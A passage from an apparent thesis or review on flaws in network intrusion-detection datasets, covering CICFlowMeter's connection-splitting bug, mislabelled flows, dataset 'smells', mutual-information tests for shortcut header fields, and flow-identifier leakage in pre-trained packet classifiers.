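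Mahoney and Chan found no checksum errors in 12 million simulated packets from DARPA 1999, whereas about 0.02% of TCP and ICMP packets in real university traffic had one. A detector could thus treat any checksum error in the simulated traffic as suspicious without raising false alarms. Six of PHAD's detections in the simulated traffic were due mainly to checksums, and only one of those was legitimate. When the simulated traffic was mixed with real traffic, no detections were due mainly to checksums.

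Capture programs can also record a packet twice. Lanvin and colleagues (2022), in *Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset and the significant differences in detection performances*, found duplicated and misordered packets in CIC-IDS-2017. Pekar and Jozsa (2024), in *Evaluating ML-based anomaly detection across datasets of varied integrity*, removed about 2.6 million duplicates from 56 million packets. The share of duplicates ranged from 3.6% on Wednesday to 6.1% on Thursday. Since the lab ran different attacks on different days, this variation might help a model distinguish types of attack. It would help separate an attack from benign traffic recorded on the same day only if the duplicates were concentrated in one of them, and daily totals do not show whether they were.

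Timestamps are a more direct problem, as Roy and Minu's results showed. Flood points out that the attacks in CSE-CIC-IDS2018 occupy narrow time windows, and some researchers have left the timestamp in their models' inputs.

### How CICFlowMeter split connections

Most users of CIC-IDS-2017 received it as a table of flows produced by CICFlowMeter. In *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen (2021) read the program's source code and found that it handled the end of TCP connections incorrectly. A FIN flag means only that its sender has no more data to send. The other side can keep sending, and the connection ends once both sides have sent a FIN. CICFlowMeter treated the first FIN as the end of the connection.

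1. A client and a server exchange data, and CICFlowMeter adds each packet to an open record.
2. The server finishes and sends a FIN. CICFlowMeter closes the record.
3. The client acknowledges the FIN and sends its own. No record is open for these addresses and ports, so CICFlowMeter starts a new one.
4. The leftover packets, usually just an ACK and a FIN, become a flow in the dataset, with the same label as the connection they belong to.

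Engelen and colleagues call these leftovers "TCP appendices", and they made up 25.9% of all flows in the dataset. Once the program handled the ends of connections correctly, the number of flows from FTP password guessing fell from 7,934 to 3,984, because most connections had appeared twice. The number of port-scan flows hardly changed, presumably because a scan rarely completes a connection.

The split distorts the features of both records. The main record lacks the closing packets, including the second FIN. The appendix has a SYN count of zero, very few packets and normally no payload, so its average packet length is low whatever the connection was for. CICFlowMeter also kept a record open after an RST packet, which aborts the connection.

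Benign connections also left appendices, so being an appendix was not enough to identify a flow as an attack. But appendices from different classes had different feature values, which Engelen and colleagues attribute to the particular attack tools. Their random forest separated these classes of appendices by forward header length, number of forward packets, smallest forward segment size and initial window size. It mainly used the SYN count and the average length of returning packets to distinguish appendices from ordinary flows. For some classes, it classified the appendices more reliably than the flows that contained the attack.

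An attack tool can determine whether a connection leaves an appendix, a separate flow record of its remaining packets. Hulk is supposed to hold connections open, but the outdated version in this dataset asked the server to close them. The server therefore sent a FIN with its reply, which made the attack ineffective and split the flow record at that point. Correcting where flow records end removed about 71,000 of the 230,000 Hulk flows.

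Pekar and Jozsa have reservations about the repair. They say commercial flow meters commonly end a record at the first FIN or RST, so the corrected flows may look less like those a company would collect. The repaired program also produces single records with more than 100 FIN or RST flags, which are hard to interpret. On this view, the rule that Engelen and colleagues corrected is partly a matter of convention. A deployed detector needs the meter on the live network to split connections in the same way as the one that produced the training data.

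### Labels from addresses and clock times

CIC-IDS-2017 labels a flow as an attack if it passed between an attacker and a victim during the scheduled attack period, regardless of what the flow contained. If the attacker's machine sent the victim harmless traffic during that period, the rule mislabels it as an attack, so a model cannot use that traffic to learn to distinguish the attack from the machine that sent it.

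Many flows labelled as attacks in TON_IoT, a dataset of traffic from internet-connected devices, are ordinary domain-name requests. Flood found that these requests made up 55% of the functioning flows in the denial-of-service class and 28% of those in the cross-site scripting class (attacks that plant malicious code in web pages). A model trained on them learns to raise an alarm when the attacker's machine looks up an address.

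In CIC-IDS-2017, many flows labelled as attacks carried no data from the attacker. Apart from port scans, the attacks in the dataset need an established connection and some payload, so Engelen and colleagues relabelled the empty flows as attempted attacks and counted them as benign in their tests. The cross-site scripting class shrank from 679 flows to 27. The table shows the F1 scores of a random forest before and after each correction.

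| Class | Original | Endings fixed | Endings fixed and empty flows relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.99 |
| Web password guessing | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| Cross-site scripting | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| Weighted average of all classes | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The weighted average did not change, because the small classes have little weight in it. A researcher who looked only at the last row would have had no reason to suspect the labels.

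The gains in the last column are hard to interpret, because moving the ambiguous flows out of the attack classes makes the task easier whatever the classifier has learned, and the final test set for cross-site scripting contained only about seven attacks. For botnet traffic, the classifier may have replaced one artefact with its opposite. The botnet's controller had rejected two out of three connections, and the original classifier recognised botnet traffic by the resulting RST packets. After the correction, the absence of RST packets became an important feature, as would be expected if the rejected connections now counted as benign. The scores for Slowhttptest, an attack that sends a web request in slow fragments, hardly changed, but the classifier began to rely on the time between packets, which a human analyst would also look at.

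Two later studies found more errors. Lanvin and colleagues found attacks in CIC-IDS-2017, including port scans, that the lab had not labelled correctly. In *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*, Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022) reported errors in the attack execution, features, documentation and labels of both CIC-IDS-2017 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018. They reconstructed the unpublished labelling rules and released corrected data.

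Flood re-examined CADE, a system meant to detect traffic unlike anything in its training data, on the original CSE-CIC-IDS2018 dataset and a corrected version, each with and without the timestamp. In each test, CADE trained on benign traffic and two attacks, and then had to detect a third. Flood obtained these F1 scores.

| Unseen attack | Original, with timestamp | Original, without | Corrected, with timestamp | Corrected, without |
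|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSH password guessing | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Hulk flood | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Infiltration | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

On the original data, CADE clearly depended on the timestamp. Flood concludes that performance degrades severely in every set-up except the original, but the table supports this only for SSH password guessing. CADE detected the other two attacks almost perfectly on the corrected data without the timestamp.

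The infiltration class suggests a reason. Its original labels missed entire stages of the attack and included duplicated benign flows. If a class contains much benign traffic, the time of recording may be its main distinguishing feature, and correcting the labels gives a model other differences to learn from. But the corrected data also has different flow records, so the table cannot separate the effect of the labels from that of the features. *CNS2022 Code*, published by the researchers who made the corrections, includes separate scripts for measuring the effect of labelling errors alone.

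Correcting a dataset does not always change the scores much. Pekar and Jozsa trained random forests on five versions of CIC-IDS-2017: the original, one corrected by Engelen and colleagues, one corrected by Lanvin and colleagues, and two of their own. Scores were high on all five. Pekar and Jozsa take this as a sign that the algorithm is robust, but also warn that high performance can hide flaws in the data. The warning fits the earlier results better, since a flexible model can find some way to separate the classes in almost any version.

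### Design smells

Most of these discoveries came from people reading packets by hand, one dataset at a time. Flood and colleagues looked for a more systematic approach in a 2024 paper that the thesis incorporates. They defined six "smells" for intrusion datasets, borrowing the term from software engineering, where it is a sign of questionable design that may or may not cause a failure.

| Smell | Meaning | Automatic measure |
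|---|---|---|
| Poor data diversity | Flows hardly vary, often because a tool ran with fixed settings | Average similarity of flows within clusters |
| Highly dependent features | A feature unrelated to how the attack works is highly predictive | Best F1 score from any single feature |
| Unclear ground truth | Flows count as attacks for no evident reason | Share of flows sent to the ports of common background services |
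| Wrong labels | The label does not match the traffic | Share of flows whose nearest neighbours mostly belong to another class |
| Traffic collapse | A mistake, such as attacking a closed port, reduces the class to a trivial pattern | Share of near-identical pairs in the most uniform cluster |
| Artificial diversity | Network faults make otherwise identical flows look different | Rates of lost or resent packets, compared with normal networks |

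For the single-feature measure, Flood trained a random forest on each feature F₁, F₂ and so on in turn, to separate one attack class C from the background traffic, and kept the best result:

HDF(C) = maxᵢ F1(Fᵢ).

For diversity, an algorithm first sorts the flows of a class into clusters C₁, C₂ and so on. Flood then samples about 100 pairs from each cluster and computes their cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two flows' features are in the same proportions. With s̄ᵢ as the average in cluster Cᵢ, the score is

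PDD(C) = Σᵢ (|Cᵢ| / |C|) × s̄ᵢ.

Traffic collapse uses the same pairs but counts those with a similarity above 0.95.

The team examined seven datasets: CIC-IDS-2017, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, UNSW-NB15, TON_IoT, Bot-IoT, ISCX 2012 and CTU-13, which contains traffic from real malware. They also checked each attack class by hand. They grouped flows with similar byte counts and the same destination port, found an example from each group in the raw packets, and answered six yes-or-no questions about it, one for each smell.

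Every dataset had problems. Of the 65 attack classes with a score, 38 scored at least 0.95 on the single-feature measure and 31 did so on traffic collapse. For comparison, Flood applied the measures to 12 anomaly-detection datasets from other fields, such as medicine and satellite imaging, and only one reached 0.95 on either of these two measures. The diversity score is less informative, because five of the 12 also scored above 0.9 on it.

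The team manually found attacks launched against closed ports in TON_IoT, Bot-IoT and CSE-CIC-IDS2018. More than 34% of TCP packets in Bot-IoT and more than 15% in CIC-IDS-2017 were retransmissions, while the usual maximum is about 3%. Such disturbances can hide how uniform a class is. Eight of the 11 Heartbleed flows in CIC-IDS-2017 had the same forward length, 7,920 bytes, and all 11 did after corrections to the data.

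A field with a high single-feature score may be a genuine signature, but comparing datasets can help rule this out. In CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the initial window size identified Hulk flows almost perfectly. In CIC-IDS-2017, a random forest trained on the same feature classified no Hulk flows correctly. The window size therefore cannot be a stable trace of the Hulk tool.

The other measures also have limits. The test for wrong labels can flag a correctly labelled class that is hard to distinguish from others. The test for background services produced about 20% false positives on CTU-13, a dataset the team had set aside while designing the measures. Some of the malware in CTU-13 does communicate through DNS requests.

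The earlier paper *Pillars of Sand*, by Engelen, Flood and colleagues, counted artefacts separately from other faults. It examined 67 attack classes in five datasets, four of which also appear in Flood's thesis, and found at least one fault in 57 classes. The most common fault, repetitive traffic, affected 27. Simulation artefacts, which the paper defines as side effects of the dataset's creation that lead to shortcut learning, affected 17. The categories overlap in practice, since a repeated reply size can also be an artefact, but the figures suggest that an intrusion dataset is more likely to be flawed in some way than to contain an obvious shortcut.

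Flood argues that the suitability of these datasets depends on the task, and does not recommend abandoning them. For example, Flood sees little reason why the smells would affect Holland and colleagues' work on identifying operating systems, for which the TTL is legitimate evidence.

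## Testing header fields before a model is trained

The argument that a detector has learned a shortcut starts with the claim that some header field predicts the label. Researchers can check this claim using only the labelled data, before training a detector.

### One comparison

The simplest test uses a classifier that compares one field with one threshold. The classifier tries every possible threshold, labels the flows on one side as attacks and the rest as benign, and keeps the threshold with the fewest errors. D'hooge, Verkerken and colleagues applied this method to 17 traffic and malware datasets in *Castles Built on Sand* and describe it as a decision tree with only a root node. In the imaginary lab where every attack and only 2% of benign flows have a TTL of 64 or less, a threshold at 64 labels 99% of flows correctly if the classes are equally large.

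The test can miss a field that separates the classes perfectly. Suppose half of the flows are attacks, all to port 445, and the benign flows are split evenly between ports 80 and 8080. Any single threshold that puts the attacks on one side puts half of the benign flows there too, so the best possible accuracy is 75%, although two thresholds, one on each side of port 445, would reach 100%.

The timestamps in the dataset that Roy and Minu examined behave similarly. Its creators first recorded only benign traffic, then recorded attacks mixed with benign traffic on the following days. A threshold at the end of the benign period would put all 741,907 attack flows on one side, along with about 2 million benign ones. Both sides would still be mostly benign, so a classifier using only that threshold would do no better than one that labelled every flow benign. Yet the boosted trees gained a lot from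 the timestamps, because trees can combine many thresholds to isolate each attack period. A linear model, which has only one boundary, had a macro-F1 of 90.6% with or without the timestamps.

### Mutual information

Mutual information avoids this problem because it does not depend on the order of the values. It measures how much knowing the field X reduces uncertainty about the label Y:

I(X; Y) = Σ P(x, y) × log₂ [P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))],

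where the sum runs over all combinations of field value and label. The ratio compares how often a combination occurs with how often it would occur if field and label were independent. If they are independent, every ratio is 1 and the sum is 0.

Take 500 attack flows and 500 benign flows with these destination ports:

| | Attack | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| **Port 22** | 450 | 50 |
| **Any other port** | 50 | 450 |

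Half of all flows go to port 22 and half are attacks, so under independence each cell would hold a quarter of the flows. The two large cells each hold 0.45 and the two small ones 0.05, which gives

I = 2 × 0.45 × log₂(0.45 / 0.25) + 2 × 0.05 × log₂(0.05 / 0.25) = 0.763 − 0.232 ≈ 0.53 bits.

When the classes are equally large, the entropy H(Y), which measures uncertainty about the label, is 1 bit. Knowing whether a flow goes to port 22 therefore removes about half of the uncertainty, although a rule that flags port 22 is right 90% of the time. In the example with ports 80, 445 and 8080, the mutual information is the full 1 bit.

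Mutual information is biased towards fields with many values. If each of the 1,000 flows has a different sequence number, each number occurs with only one label, and the mutual information is 1 bit even if the numbers are random. Overlap counts also need caution. *Beyond Measurement Metrics* (2026) reports that 87% of the flow identifiers in ISCX VPN-nonVPN occur in only one application. A model could use these identifiers as a shortcut, but the pattern is expected because one conversation normally belongs to one application.

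Adjusted mutual information, or AMI, subtracts what chance alone would produce. Vinh, Epps and Bailey, in *Information Theoretic Measures for Clusterings Comparison*, developed the correction for comparing ways of grouping data. In the version that Wang and colleagues use for packets,

AMI(X, Y) = (I(X; Y) − E[I]) / (max{H(X), H(Y)} − E[I]),

where E[I] is the average mutual information after randomly shuffling the labels. Shuffling makes no difference to the 1,000 unique sequence numbers, so E[I] is also 1 bit and the AMI is 0. For the port 22 example, E[I] is less than 0.001 bits and the AMI stays at about 0.53.

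However, the denominator can penalise a field too heavily. Suppose the attacks are spread evenly over 50 ports and the benign flows over 50 others. The port then determines the label, but H(X) is 6.64 bits and the AMI is only about 0.14. A ranking by AMI would place this field well below the port 22 field, which is wrong for one flow in ten.

### Destination port as the only input

The most thorough test of this kind is in *Establishing the Contaminating Effect of Metadata Feature Inclusion* (D'hooge, Verkerken and colleagues, 2022), which used the destination port as the only input for classifying traffic in ten datasets. Researchers usually delete IP addresses before training, but they often keep the destination port because some attacks target particular services.

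The team merged all attacks into one class and sampled equal numbers of attack and benign flows, so random guessing would score 50%. They then trained a random forest of ten trees, each up to 16 levels deep, which is enough to isolate individual ports, and repeated everything ten times. The table shows the accuracy for each dataset as a whole. NSL-KDD has no port field, so its result uses the equivalent "service" field and the official test set.

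| Dataset | Accuracy from destination port alone |
|---|---|
| CIDDS-002 | 96.3% |
| CIC-IDS-2017 | 91.8% |
| CIC-DDoS2019 | 91.7% |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 89.7% |
| UNSW-NB15 | 75.7% |
| NSL-KDD | 75.4% |
| CIC-DoS2017 | 71.6% |
| CIDDS-001 | 71.2% |
| CTU-13 | 70.6% |
| ISCX 2012 | 66.3% |

D'hooge and colleagues give the range of scores as 70% to 100%, but ISCX 2012 and several individual attacks fall slightly below it. The scores depend mainly on how much the ports used by attack and benign traffic overlap. In one ISCX 2012 recording, 32,034 of 32,183 flooding flows targeted port 80, which the simulated users also used to browse the web, and accuracy was only 57.9%. CIDDS-002, by contrast, contains only port scans, which reach many ports the simulated users never contacted.

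The forest processes one flow at a time, so it cannot measure a scan's spread over many ports, which is part of how a scan works and might be called an attack signature. It can only learn which ports were rare in the benign traffic, which depends on the services the lab chose to simulate.

These accuracies also apply only to balanced data. In CIC-IDS-2017, the forest caught 99.1% of attacks but flagged 15.4% of the benign flows excluded by balancing. If one flow in 100 were an attack, only about 6% of its alarms would be correct. The port alone would be a poor detector, though a larger model could avoid many of these false alarms by using other fields.

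D'hooge and colleagues also list 29 published papers whose models included the destination port, the service or similar fields such as addresses and timestamps. In one of them, which had 169 citations by March 2022, an automatic feature selection method picked the port and the service as top features. Other papers tried to remove the addresses but then computed new features by grouping flows by address, which reintroduced the same information. The list shows that such models pass peer review, but not how common they are, because the team did not count papers that left these fields out.

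D'hooge and colleagues also tested the source port, a temporary number that should be unrelated to the attack unless a tool sets it. It still separated the classes with 60% to more than 90% accuracy. They point out that operating systems use different ranges, 32768 to 60999 on one of their Linux machines and 1025 to 65535 on a Windows machine. If a lab attacked only from Linux and ran its other machines on Windows, any source port outside the Linux range would identify a flow as benign.

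### Ranking every field

Someone has to suspect a field before testing it on its own. BiasSeeker, which Wang and colleagues presented in January 2026, instead starts with all the fields in a capture. It extracts each packet's fields with tshark, the command-line version of the packet analyser Wireshark, and converts them to numbers. It then drops constant and trivial fields, such as the packet's position in the file, and ranks the rest by their AMI with the label. A person reviews the highest-ranked fields and sorts the suspicious ones into three categories, each with its own follow-up.

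| Category | Examples | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Data-leakage identifiers | IP addresses, ports, server name | Hide them and compare accuracy |
| Relative artefacts | Sequence and acknowledgement numbers, TCP timestamps | Compare the AMI of raw values and of differences |
| Task-agnostic fields | Window size, checksums, TTL | Compare their distributions between datasets |

The server name is the name of the website or service that a client usually sends unencrypted when it sets up an encrypted connection. The middle category contains numbers that count up from an arbitrary start. The raw sequence number mostly reveals which connection a packet belongs to, while the difference between two successive numbers shows how much data the sender transmitted. BiasSeeker therefore measures

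ΔAMI = AMI(raw value, label) − AMI(relative value, label).

Wang and colleagues applied the method to 19 public datasets on VPN use, malware and encrypted applications. Addresses and ports ranked near the top for all three tasks. ΔAMI was largest in the malware data, especially for TCP timestamps. Wang and colleagues suggest that malware families may have fixed or correlated timing patterns. It seems at least as likely that each family ran on a particular machine during a particular period, which the clock values would reveal.

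For task-agnostic fields, BiasSeeker uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution P is from another, Q:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) × log [P(x) / Q(x)].

The divergence between two distributions is 0 if they are identical and has no upper limit. Wang and colleagues compared recordings of the same applications on two networks. One was stable and ran at 100 megabits per second, and the other ran at 10 megabits per second with delays of about 200 milliseconds and 2.5% to 5% packet loss. The divergence between the recordings was 2.36 for the TCP window size, 0.53 for the TCP flags and 0.05 for the IP length.

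The window size depends on network conditions, so a detector that learned typical values on one network may misclassify traffic on another. But the comparison covers only a fast and a slow network, so a field that is stable across both could still depend on the attacker's operating system. Because the recordings contain application traffic rather than attacks, they also cannot show whether an attack would have a recognisable window size on both networks.

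Wang and colleagues then hid fields from a decision tree and from NetMamba, a neural network that reads raw packet bytes. These are the accuracies on the two malware datasets, with NetMamba's first and the decision tree's second.

| Fields set to zero | USTC-TFC2016 | Ransomware |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% / 98.1% | 39.1% / 38.1% |
| Addresses and ports | 96.6% / 96.5% | 28.7% / 27.2% |
| TCP timestamps | 98.4% / 98.2% | 40.8% / 35.0% |
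| TTL | 97.9% / 97.8% | 39.7% / 39.7% |
| Window size | 98.6% / 97.6% | 40.6% / 38.1% |

Both datasets were used here to sort traffic into several classes rather than simply to detect attacks. USTC-TFC2016 has 20 classes of malicious and benign traffic, and the ransomware task is to name one of ten families, which random guessing would get right 10% of the time. Hiding the addresses and ports was the only change that clearly hurt both models' performance. Each ransomware test used about 500 flows, so changes of two or three percentage points may be due to chance.

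Timestamps were strongly associated with the label in the malware data, yet accuracy rose slightly in three of the four comparisons when they were hidden. A field can evidently predict the label well even if the models do not depend on it, and AMI alone could not have shown this.

### Kitsune and the packet count

A single-feature test can also show that a benchmark is too easy for the model it is meant to evaluate. Kitsune, an anomaly detector by Mirsky and colleagues, computes 115 statistics of recent traffic for each packet. It passes them to 12 autoencoders, neural networks that learn to reproduce normal inputs and make larger errors on unfamiliar ones. A final autoencoder combines their errors into an anomaly score. Kitsune's test data included a two-hour recording of the Mirai malware infecting a Wi-Fi network with three PCs and nine internet-connected devices.

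Arp and colleagues compared Kitsune with a method that only counts packets in a ten-second window. From clean traffic, they computed the quartiles Q₁ and Q₃ of this count, between which the middle half of the values lie. The method raises an alarm when the count falls outside the range

Q₁ − 1.5 × (Q₃ − Q₁) to Q₃ + 1.5 × (Q₃ − Q₁).

This is the usual rule for marking outliers in a box plot. The first row below gives the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a random attack packet receives a higher score than a random benign one.

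| | Kitsune | Packet count |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.968 | 0.998 |
| Recall with 0.1% false alarms | 88.2% | 99.6% |
| Recall with no false alarms | 87.3% | 99.6% |

The recording makes the attack easy to detect by counting packets. According to figures from Jacobs and colleagues, traffic rose from about 1,700 packets per minute in the first 70 minutes to about 12,800 afterwards. Arp and colleagues also noticed that all benign activity seems to stop when the attack begins. They suspect that individual observations had been merged, in which case detectors could benefit from a spurious correlation. The absence of benign traffic helps the packet count, which gives every packet in a window the same label and would otherwise raise false alarms on harmless packets sent during the attack.

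A packet count's success does not prove that Kitsune relies on one, so Jacobs and colleagues investigated by training a small decision tree to imitate Kitsune's anomaly scores. A tree with three branches, which used only packet counts over windows of about one minute and 1.5 seconds, reproduced the scores with an R² of 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect match. They then altered the recording by spreading out the infected devices' ARP requests, which ask for the hardware address belonging to an IP address. As the volume of traffic fell, Kitsune's scores fell to the level of benign traffic. The change also produced unusually high scores for some benign packets.

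An aggressive scan produces many packets on any network, so a high packet rate is not an artefact in the way a TTL is. The problem is that the recording contains only a very conspicuous infection, whereas Arp and colleagues expect a real one to account for a tiny share of traffic. They argue only that this experiment cannot justify Kitsune's complexity. They do not claim that a packet count would find Mirai in practice or that Kitsune cannot detect other attacks.

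### High scores from easy attacks

A field can predict the label almost perfectly because the attack is easy to detect. Jacobs and colleagues acknowledge of their own method that if a few features are enough to imitate a classifier, the classifier may have found a shortcut, or the problem may be simple enough not to need machine learning.

Roy and Minu's results include likely examples of easy attacks. Using only flow behaviour, even their linear model detected 94.0% of denial-of-service flows and 91.9% of scanning flows. These attacks work through large volumes of traffic and rapid sequences of connections. The same model detected 99.8% of SQL injection flows, which is harder to interpret because SQL injection hides database commands in a web request, and volumes and timings do not reveal them. The model may have recognised the attack tool's pattern of requests, which could be a signature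 of the tool or just a result of its settings in this lab.

No score can show whether a field reflects an artefact or an attack signature. The uniform reply size in CIC-IDS-2017 is an artefact, but it could have the same AMI as the unfinished connections in a SYN flood, which are a signature. A high score therefore justifies investigating a field, but not deleting it automatically.

### Low scores from fields that work together

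A low score is no more conclusive, because a field that is useless alone may be decisive in combination, as Guyon and Elisseeff (2003) point out in *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection*. The standard example is the exclusive-or, a rule that is true if exactly one of two conditions holds. The earlier case of two attacking machines with different TTLs and window sizes has this form. With 250 flows per combination, it looks like this:

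| | Large window | Small window |
|---|---|---|
| **TTL of 61** | 250 attack flows | 250 benign flows |
| **TTL of 125** | 250 benign flows | 250 attack flows |

Half of the flows with each TTL value are attacks, and so are half of the flows with each window size. Each field alone therefore has zero mutual information with the label, and no threshold on either field does better than guessing. Together, the two fields have 1 bit of mutual information with the label, which is enough to determine it exactly.

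BiasSeeker's ranking relies on the claim that every shortcut must be associated with the label on its own. A model that learned the table above would be a counterexample, because it would classify every flow correctly from two artefacts that each have a mutual information of 0 with the label.

Such perfect balance is unlikely in real traffic, but the ranking can fail without it. If the first attacking machine sent 300 flows and the second 200, with the benign flows unchanged, each field would have a mutual information of about 0.007 bits. Both fields would technically satisfy the claim, but neither would rank near the top of a list, even though the two together would still determine the label.

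Genuine signatures can also depend on a combination of fields. For example, a dataset might contain two attacks, password guessing through many short connections to port 22 and a denial-of-service attack that holds connections to port 80 open. The benign traffic consists of long remote logins on port 22 and short visits to websites on port 80. If all four groups are equally large, neither the port nor the duration predicts the label alone, but together they identify every attack.

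This example also weakens D'hooge and colleagues' argument for removing the destination port from all datasets. They reason that the port becomes a shortcut if its values are distributed differently in attack and benign traffic, and is useless if the distributions are the same. In the example the distributions are the same, but a detector still needs the port to tell password guessing from web browsing.

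Testing pairs of fields would expose both examples, and a dataset with 80 features has 3,160 pairs. But if the label depends on the exclusive-or of three fields, every pair can be uninformative, and there are 82,160 groups of three to test. Testing how much each field adds to all the others requires fewer tests, but it misses duplicates because two fields that carry the same information add nothing to each other. Examining a trained model can narrow the search because the model already uses particular combinations.

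## Header fields that identify the flow, and how data are split

A header field can produce a nearly perfect test score even if it is useless for recognising attacks. The TCP sequence number reveals little about whether a packet is hostile, but it identifies the packet's flow. If researchers put some packets of a flow into the training set and others into the test set, a model can recognise the flow and recall its label. This shortcut comes from how the data are split, so it would exist even in flawlessly recorded laboratory traffic.

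### How a packet gives away its flow

All packets of a flow share their addresses, ports and protocol, which identify the flow explicitly. Sequence numbers, acknowledgement numbers and TCP timestamps also identify it implicitly, because packets of the same flow have similar values (Zhao, Dettori and colleagues, 2025, *The Sweet Danger of Sugar*). Here are four invented packets from two flows, split at random.

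| Packet | Flow | Sequence number | TCP timestamp | Label | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 3,100,000,400 | 88,200,100 | Attack | Training |
| 2 | A | 3,100,001,848 | 88,200,112 | Attack | Test |
| 3 | B | 912,000,050 | 415,000,300 | Benign | Training |
| 4 | B | 912,000,700 | 415,000,341 | Benign | Test |

Suppose a model copies the label of the training packet with the nearest sequence number. Packet 2 is 1,448 away from packet 1 and about 2.2 billion away from packet 3, so the model labels it an attack. Packet 4 is 650 away from packet 3, so the model labels it benign. Test accuracy is 100%. But if the attacker opens another connection with the same tool, the operating system picks a new initial sequence number. If that number is 1,500,000,000, the nearest training packet is packet 3 and the model misses the attack.

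This also works with many flows. A sequence number can take about 4.3 billion values. If the training set contains 10,000 flows that each carried 100,000 bytes in each direction, the sequence number of an unrelated packet falls within the range of at least one flow about 21% of the time. Its sequence and acknowledgement numbers both fall within the ranges of the same flow, producing a false match, only about five times in a million.

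A neural network that reads raw bytes can identify a flow from the first two bytes of its sequence numbers, without computing distances between them. These two bytes change only once per 65,536 bytes of data, so they are nearly constant in a short flow. The adjusted mutual information from the previous section can miss this shortcut because it treats every distinct number as a separate category and ignores how close the numbers are.

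### Pre-trained packet models

Zhao and colleagues studied the problem in models borrowed from language processing. These models have an encoder, which converts a packet into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a small classifier, which assigns a label to the embedding. Developers first pre-train the encoder on unlabelled traffic, typically by hiding some bytes and training it to fill them in. They then train the classifier on labelled packets, either leaving the encoder unchanged ("frozen") or adjusting it at the same time ("fine-tuning"). Freezing shows how useful the pre-training was, because the encoder cannot learn anything new from the labels.

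The team tested five published models and one of their own, Pcap-Encoder, which they pre-trained to answer questions about header fields. The hardest task was to identify which of 120 websites a single packet came from. The packets came from CSTNET-TLS1.3, a dataset of encrypted web traffic without the opening messages that might name the site. The team divided the data using either a random packet split, which ignored flows, or a per-flow split, which kept all packets of a flow in the same set. The table gives the accuracy. Random guessing would be correct about 0.8% of the time.

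| Model | Random split, frozen | Random split, fine-tuned | Per-flow split, frozen | Per-flow split, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ET-BERT | 17.5% | 97.4% | 10.9% | 28.0% |
| YaTC | 26.8% | 98.2% | 15.5% | 36.6% |
| NetMamba | 13.5% | 97.4% | 8.8% | 40.7% |
| TrafficFormer | 53.3% | 86.0% | 29.7% | 43.7% |
| netFound | 10.8% | 71.0% | 1.9% | 39.9% |
| Pcap-Encoder | 85.7% | 88.6% | 71.0% | 77.3% |

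The published models did well only when the data were split at random and the models were fine-tuned. Flow recognition explains only part of the difference between the splits, because the team also balanced the training data for the per-flow split by cutting every website down to the size of the smallest, about 820 packets. In a related test on whole flows, ET-BERT improved when the team returned to a larger, unbalanced training set.

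A further experiment avoids this problem by keeping the random split and changing only the fields. ET-BERT's input excluded the IP header and ports but included the implicit identifiers. When Zhao and colleagues randomised the sequence numbers, acknowledgement numbers and timestamps in the test packets, accuracy fell from 97.4% to 19.5%. This drop probably overstates the model's dependence on the fields because, as *Shortcut in Generalization* (2026) notes, altering a field can hurt a model just by making the test data unlike the training data. When Zhao and colleagues randomised the fields in both sets and retrained the model, accuracy was 52.2%. Removing the information in the identifiers therefore lowered accuracy by about 45 percentage points, which the model could not recover from other fields.

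Pre-training contributed almost nothing to the high score. ET-BERT still reached 97.1% when the team replaced its pre-trained weights with random ones before fine-tuning. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026) suggest why its pre-training is so weak in *Understanding Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Encrypted Traffic*. ET-BERT reads overlapping pairs of bytes, so it divides the bytes a, b, c, d into (a, b), (b, c) and (c, d). To fill in the hidden pair (b, c), it can copy b from the pair before and c from the pair after, without learning anything about how packets work.

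### One identifier can replace another

Wickramasinghe, Shaghaghi and colleagues (2025) reviewed classifiers that read raw traffic in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"). Some of the studies they reviewed hid addresses and ports, but none hid the fields that reveal a session less directly. These fields include the three implicit identifiers, as well as the IP identification field, which some systems increase by one per packet, and the IP checksum, which is similar for neighbouring packets of similar length.

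The team then ran 348 experiments with ET-BERT and YaTC, retraining the model each time they hid a different set of fields. They used ten websites from CSTNET-TLS1.3 and ten from CipherSpectrum, their own new dataset. These are ET-BERT's accuracies for single packets.

| Hidden fields | CSTNET-TLS1.3 | CipherSpectrum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| Addresses and ports | 97% | 79% |
| Addresses, ports, IP identification, checksum, sequence and acknowledgement numbers | 96% | 68% |
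| Addresses, ports, TCP options (including timestamps) and window size | 94% | 76% |
| All of the above | 83% | 62% |
| Everything except the encrypted payload | 13% | 12% |

With addresses and ports already hidden, hiding the sequence numbers and related fields lowered performance on CSTNET-TLS1.3 by only one percentage point, and hiding the TCP options and window size lowered it by three. Hiding both groups lowered it by 14. The model could evidently use either group in place of the other, so removing them one at a time would have suggested that neither mattered much. The effect was smaller on CipherSpectrum, where the separate losses of 11 and 3 points add up to nearly the joint loss of 17.

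The last row is close to the 10% expected from guessing, so ET-BERT learned almost nothing from the encrypted content. But some of the header information it used may not be specific to a flow. A window size, for instance, can reflect the server's operating system as well as the individual connection.

Ports can also identify a flow without addresses. *Beyond Measurement Metrics* reports that 87% of the flow identifiers in ISCX VPN-nonVPN, which consist of only the source port, destination port and protocol, belong to a single application. This figure is an unweighted average over 15 applications, so the file-copying program SCP, with 26 flows, counts as much as Skype, with 4,671. The equivalent figure for packets is 78%, and it varies widely between applications. For Netflix, 88% of the identifiers are unique to it, but they account for only 23% of its packets because a few busy flows share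 their identifiers with other applications.

Unique identifiers inflate a score only if the training data include the same flow. In the same paper, a boosted tree classifier that used only the two ports and the sequence number reached 93.3% accuracy, about the same as a convolutional network given the first 600 bytes of each packet without the IP addresses (93.6%). Source ports and initial sequence numbers are largely arbitrary, so the most plausible explanation is that the tree classifier recognised flows from its training data.

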